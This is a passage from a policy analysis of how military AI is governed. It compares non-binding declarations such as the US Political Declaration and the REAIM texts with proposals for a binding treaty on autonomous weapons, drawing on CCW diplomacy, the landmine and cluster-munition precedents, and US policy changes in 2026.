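The US working paper is the best evidence for the critics. The United States, a leading opponent of a treaty, proposed a voluntary text, to be written over five years, in the same forum where seven other states were asking for a binding one. In Shaffer and Pollack's terms, this is soft law as an antagonist to hard law. The United States also used the declarations' vocabulary in the paper, warning against measures that would "hamper responsible innovation".

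But it is evidence about a new voluntary text, and the critics' claim concerns existing ones. The arguments that Edwards and 日本時事新聞 report from the paper are about speed, flexibility and the merits of autonomy, and none is that the Political Declaration or REAIM has made a treaty unnecessary. The United States had opposed a treaty before it had a declaration, and by November 2026 it had declined to endorse the latest REAIM text, so neither text is likely to have been essential to its position.

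Some governments that endorsed a non-binding text still wanted a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama endorsed the REAIM text in February 2026 and nine months later were asking for 25 days of treaty negotiations. They are weak evidence of how such texts affect undecided governments, because governments willing to back the most ambitious proposal under discussion were never likely to be dissuaded by a list of recommendations.

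Japan is a better test. It co-sponsored the six governments' non-binding proposal in March 2022, so its preference for non-binding rules came before it endorsed the US Declaration in November 2023. In May 2024 it told the UN that it wanted effective rules and not legally binding provisions, and the timing of that statement fits the critique. Japan argued that rules would not be effective unless the countries with advanced technology took part.

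Support for negotiations grew while the declarations were in circulation. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the experts' draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number was over 70, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the campaign's own research team. Support might have grown faster without the declarations, but there is no slowdown in these numbers to support the critics' case.

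There is also little sign that the declarations took time diplomats needed for the treaty. The expert group kept its two weeks of meetings in 2026, the year of the third REAIM summit. Lack of time did not hold back the annual meeting of CCW parties in November 2025, which lasted 31 minutes and skipped its general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will.

The CCW's consensus rule is a simpler explanation for the lack of a treaty. The United States and Russia oppose one, and either could block it there even if none of the voluntary texts since 2023 existed.

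This explanation is right about Geneva but incomplete, because the treaty's supporters could get around the consensus rule through a majority vote in the General Assembly or through the Article 8 route, which needs 65 CCW parties. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave its count midway through the Review Conference, and that looks like enough for the Article 8 route even if some of the 98 are not parties. By the end of the conference, the supporters had used neither route.

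Complacency caused by the declarations could be part of the reason. A more likely reason is the worry Japan expressed that a treaty would achieve little if the main military powers refused to join.

### Treaties without the major powers

日本時事新聞 warns that if North Korea, Russia, China and the United States all stayed out of a protocol, Japan would accept limits on its own weapons that did not apply to its neighbours' weapons.

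The Future of Life Institute (2024) answers that states agreed on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention at the height of the Cold War. These examples prove less than they seem to, because Washington and Moscow both wanted those treaties despite their rivalry, and both now oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons.

The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions are closer precedents, because other states negotiated both outside the CCW and without the United States, Russia or China. In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on mines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. That October, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban, and they signed one in December 1997. In 2006 the CCW's Review Conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate on cluster munitions. Norway responded by starting separate talks, and states adopted a ban in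 May 2008.

In both cases a weak result in Geneva led to a stronger treaty elsewhere. Supporters of the bans also resisted a later attempt to replace the strong rule with a weaker one. In 2011 the United States backed a CCW protocol that would have allowed many of the cluster munitions that the new convention prohibited, but a group of states used the consensus rule to block it, which this time helped the campaigners.

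The bans on landmines and cluster munitions had some effect on countries that never joined. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, citing weak demand and the political climate. But Russia has used both kinds of weapon extensively in Ukraine, and the United States has sent both to Ukraine. Lithuania left the cluster munition convention in 2025. It has also withdrawn from the landmine treaty, as have Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland, citing the threat from Russia. A treaty without the major powers can change behaviour, but its members may leave when they feel threatened by a country outside it.

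Autonomous weapons would also be harder to stigmatise than anti-personnel mines, which are recognisable when dug up. The invented munition that targets people could have the same casing, camera and explosive as a version that targets only tanks, so an inspector might not be able to tell from the wreckage which version it was. Governments that joined a treaty could still refuse to build, buy or host the version that targets people, but they would find it much harder to prove that someone else had used it.

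## Whether the declarations restrain the states that endorse them

The defenders' main practical claim is that a voluntary text can change what armed forces do sooner than a treaty can. Governments can endorse one within months, and their officials can then compare policies, share ways of testing software and help each other set up legal reviews. States that distrust binding rules can join because they risk very little. On this view, an army with no procedure for reviewing AI-enabled weapons eventually adopts one because a partner showed it how.

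Military cooperation is another motive to comply. In *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, Michael Depp, a researcher at CNAS, wrote that countries might object to integrating their forces with autonomous systems they consider unsafe. He wanted Washington to court countries where it hoped to base these systems, such as the Philippines. A government that wants to operate alongside the United States may therefore find it useful to meet a shared standard, even if nobody can force it to.

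### The endorsers' meeting and what followed

Endorsers of the US Declaration met near Washington on 19 and 20 March 2024. According to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024), 46 of the 54 endorsing states attended, along with 14 observers that had not endorsed the declaration. The agenda drew heavily on the Pentagon's practice. The chief architect of its Responsible AI Toolkit, an online guide for officials, showed delegates how the toolkit works and answered their questions.

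The endorsers divided the ten measures among three working groups:

| Working group | Led by | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | Well-defined uses, testing, safeguards against failure |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | Training, documentation, appropriate care |
| Oversight | Austria | Legal review, oversight by senior officials, unintended bias |

Madeline Mortelmans, a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that the declaration should be "not just a piece of paper" and that the aim was to build states' ability to meet its standards. Mallory Stewart of the State Department saw an advantage in governments discussing their difficulties with one another, without the campaigners and companies that attend REAIM. Officials probably do speak more frankly in private meetings, but the privacy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell what the meetings achieved.

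The endorsers planned to meet again in 2025, but it is unclear whether they did. After the A Coruña summit, Horowitz and Kahn suggested in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that REAIM could take on some of the capacity-building work "previously done" under the US Declaration. Their wording implies that the US-led work had stopped or shrunk by then. Similar work continued elsewhere. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026), a study funded by South Korea and Spain, reports on regional consultations about responsible military AI held in 2025.

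### What happens if an endorser ignores the text

Ahead of the Seoul summit, Stop Killer Robots' *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024) warned states not to "get distracted" from negotiating a treaty. The campaign objected that REAIM was also an industry event, with an exhibition and companies that had an interest in selling military AI. The campaign also wanted governments to explain what would count as "responsible" and to address current practice, including Israel's use of software to suggest people to strike in Gaza.

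Israel had not endorsed the US Declaration as of March 2024, according to Depp, so its use of targeting software in Gaza mainly shows the limits of the declaration's reach. The example is still difficult for supporters who stress that these declarations cover such software. The campaign's other example, American use of targeting software in Iraq and Syria, concerns a state that had endorsed the declaration.

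By the A Coruña summit, the campaign's complaint was about enforcement. Stop Killer Robots (2026) said the "unenforceable guidelines" it expected from the meeting were not enough, and called for laws on both military AI and autonomous weapons.

Suppose an endorser sends the invented munition to the front after one week of testing. The US Declaration gives other endorsers no right to see the test results, and the endorser's government decides what to publish. The 2026 REAIM text encourages states to share details of national oversight only "where consistent with national security", Reuters reported. If a journalist obtained the results, other governments could complain, but the US Declaration provides no body to hear the complaint and no penalty. They would also struggle to show that a week was too short, because the US Declaration calls for "rigorous" testing without setting a minimum.

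A treaty would not solve all of this, since even the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. But a treaty can impose duties that are easier to check. Members of the landmine treaty must report on their stockpiles every year and destroy them within four years of joining. A government that breaks a treaty also breaks international law, which gives its critics a more definite objection than a failure to take "appropriate steps".

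### REAIM loses the major powers

Support for the REAIM texts grew between the first two summits and then fell. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, gives the figures for 2023 and 2024 and the positions of the two largest military powers.

| Summit | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
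| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 35 at the close, later 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Of the 85 states that attended in A Coruña, well over half left without endorsing the document. Others joined later, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) page lists 45 endorsers. Some have armies or companies with a direct interest in these weapons, including Ukraine, which is fighting a war with drones, and Türkiye, where STM makes the Kargu-2 munition.

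No government has officially explained its decision, according to Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026), so the reasons come from delegates and observers. Several attendees told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made countries hesitant to sign anything jointly. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible restrictions but fear limiting themselves while their adversaries do not. Yasmin Afina, who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable with the more concrete policies in the new text, even though it was non-binding. RSIS adds that the summit lost momentum when it was delayed from 2025 to 2026.

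A commentator cited in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, however, argued that Beijing found principles such as "responsible use" too vague and thought the framework would entrench the advantage of states that had moved early. This is one person's interpretation, not a Chinese government statement.

Afina's explanation fits the United States fairly well, since it endorsed the less detailed 2024 text. But the US administration also changed between the two summits, and there is no good way to separate the two causes. The 2026 text also made compromises. RSIS found that it left out three of the five core recommendations of REAIM's own Global Commission: a binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a network of experts.

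This weakens the claim that soft texts keep the major powers engaged. The claim looked right in The Hague, where both the United States and China endorsed the Call to Action. Three years later both still sent delegations, but substantially smaller ones than in Seoul, according to Horowitz and Kahn. If the major powers stop supporting the texts as soon as they become specific, defenders have to choose between wide membership and useful content, much as treaty supporters do.

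Horowitz and Kahn would put content ahead of US and Chinese participation. They argue that middle powers created REAIM and should continue it, inviting Washington and Beijing without worrying about how much they participate. They say armies are adopting AI now and most want to learn how to use it safely. That is a reasonable case for continuing the summits, though it gives up one of the main advantages that defenders claim declarations have over a treaty. As of late February 2026, nobody had announced a host for a fourth summit.

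### US policy since the declaration

The United States is a poor test of whether the declaration creates new policy, because its policy predates the declaration. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* took effect on 25 January 2023, about three weeks before the declaration's launch in The Hague. Depp, who supported the declaration, found that its first version essentially restated principles from existing US documents, and warned that "talking only to those who already agree does little to change behavior".

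A promise to other governments might still make an existing policy harder to weaken. The Trump administration's 2026 changes are a chance to look for that effect.

In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded with coercive measures that Liang calls unprecedented.

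In June, President Trump went further with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which accuses earlier administrations of "undue bureaucracy", rescinds the previous national security memorandum on AI, and gives the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon must then review the directive every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle.

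Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week later. He credited the directive with procedures to ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within a limited area, can be shut off, and resist enemy manipulation. He feared that a rushed revision could shorten testing or reduce commanders' room for judgment, which could cause friendly fire or civilian deaths. An adversary might provoke such an accident to get an ally to close its bases to American forces.

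The memorandum also keeps much of what the declaration asks for. It requires rigorous testing, holds commanders accountable, and calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It orders a training curriculum that covers the limitations of AI as well as its capabilities. The update to the directive, due by 3 September, was still pending in late July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Whether the revision weakens the directive's safeguards will depend on its wording and on how the Pentagon applies it. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it has applied the directive so far.

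Neither Trump's memorandum nor Gallego's letter mentions the Political Declaration. The omission from the letter is more telling, because Gallego was defending the kind of safeguards the declaration recommends and had an obvious reason to remind Hegseth that the United States had urged more than 50 other governments to adopt them. Instead he cited the directive and the danger to American troops, civilians and alliances. One letter is slight evidence, but it gives no sign that the declaration had become a useful argument in Washington.

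Congress could restrain the Pentagon more firmly. The draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June would write the directive's review process into law. Liang reports that it would also require a way for operators to intervene, records of how systems select targets, and a database of failures and near misses. It would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, which would restore in domestic law much of what the declaration lost in November 2023. In the same bill, however, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. The Pentagon had also proposed cutting the budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds. Liang considered the bill's passage through the full Congress uncertain.

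Meanwhile the Pentagon is trying to acquire uncrewed systems much faster. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, whose mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems. Officials want the command to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Many of the systems may be remotely flown drones rather than autonomous weapons.

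None of this clearly violates any measure in the declaration. The declaration sets no limit on how many systems an army buys or how quickly, and "any lawful use" is compatible with a promise to obey the law. A government could loosen its policy considerably and still claim, with some justification, to be following all ten measures. This supports the critics' view that the text restrains very little, at least in the country that wrote it.

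There is much less evidence about the other endorsers. The best evidence of an effect would be a government that adopted a new rule on military AI and gave a declaration as its reason. The officials who spoke to Breaking Defense cited no such case, though they could hardly be expected to have one days after a first meeting. Horowitz and Kahn and RSIS, writing two years later and sympathetic to REAIM, don't cite one either. Nor does the campaign identify in its statements an endorser that fielded a weapon or dropped a safeguard because a declaration made doing so easier to justify. The declarations may have affected these governments in ways that outsiders can't see, or they may have had no effect.

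### The drone declaration of 2016

The United States had tried this method before, in October 2016, when it and more than 40 other governments issued the *Joint Declaration for the Export and Subsequent Use of Armed or Strike-Enabled Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*. In this short, non-binding text, they asked exporters of armed drones to consider a buyer's record of keeping its international commitments, and promised further discussions. China and Israel, both important exporters, did not join.

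In July 2020, the first Trump administration loosened US export rules by announcing that it would treat large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour more leniently under the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement among exporting states. This made drones such as the Reaper easier to sell. The 2016 declaration contained no threshold of its own, so the United States could make the change without clearly violating it. Supporters argued that China was winning customers whom Washington had turned away, which is Brekelmans's dilemma applied to drone exports.

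The parallel is imperfect because the drone declaration covered sales, while the 2023 text covers how armies develop and use AI. Sales are also easier to observe than software tests. If a voluntary text could not prevent its sponsor from relaxing a visible policy within four years, a similar text would probably not prevent a state from relaxing a secret one.

### The understanding between Trump and Xi

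The United States and China, which did not endorse the A Coruña text, have since reached an even less formal understanding. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

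This offers some encouragement to defenders of informal methods, since no treaty proposal has brought Washington and Beijing even that close. But without a text, other governments cannot tell what the two leaders meant by "involved". A commander who launches the hypothetical munition over a stretch of front line is involved in the attacks that follow, and so is a supervisor who has ten seconds to approve a target that a computer has chosen.
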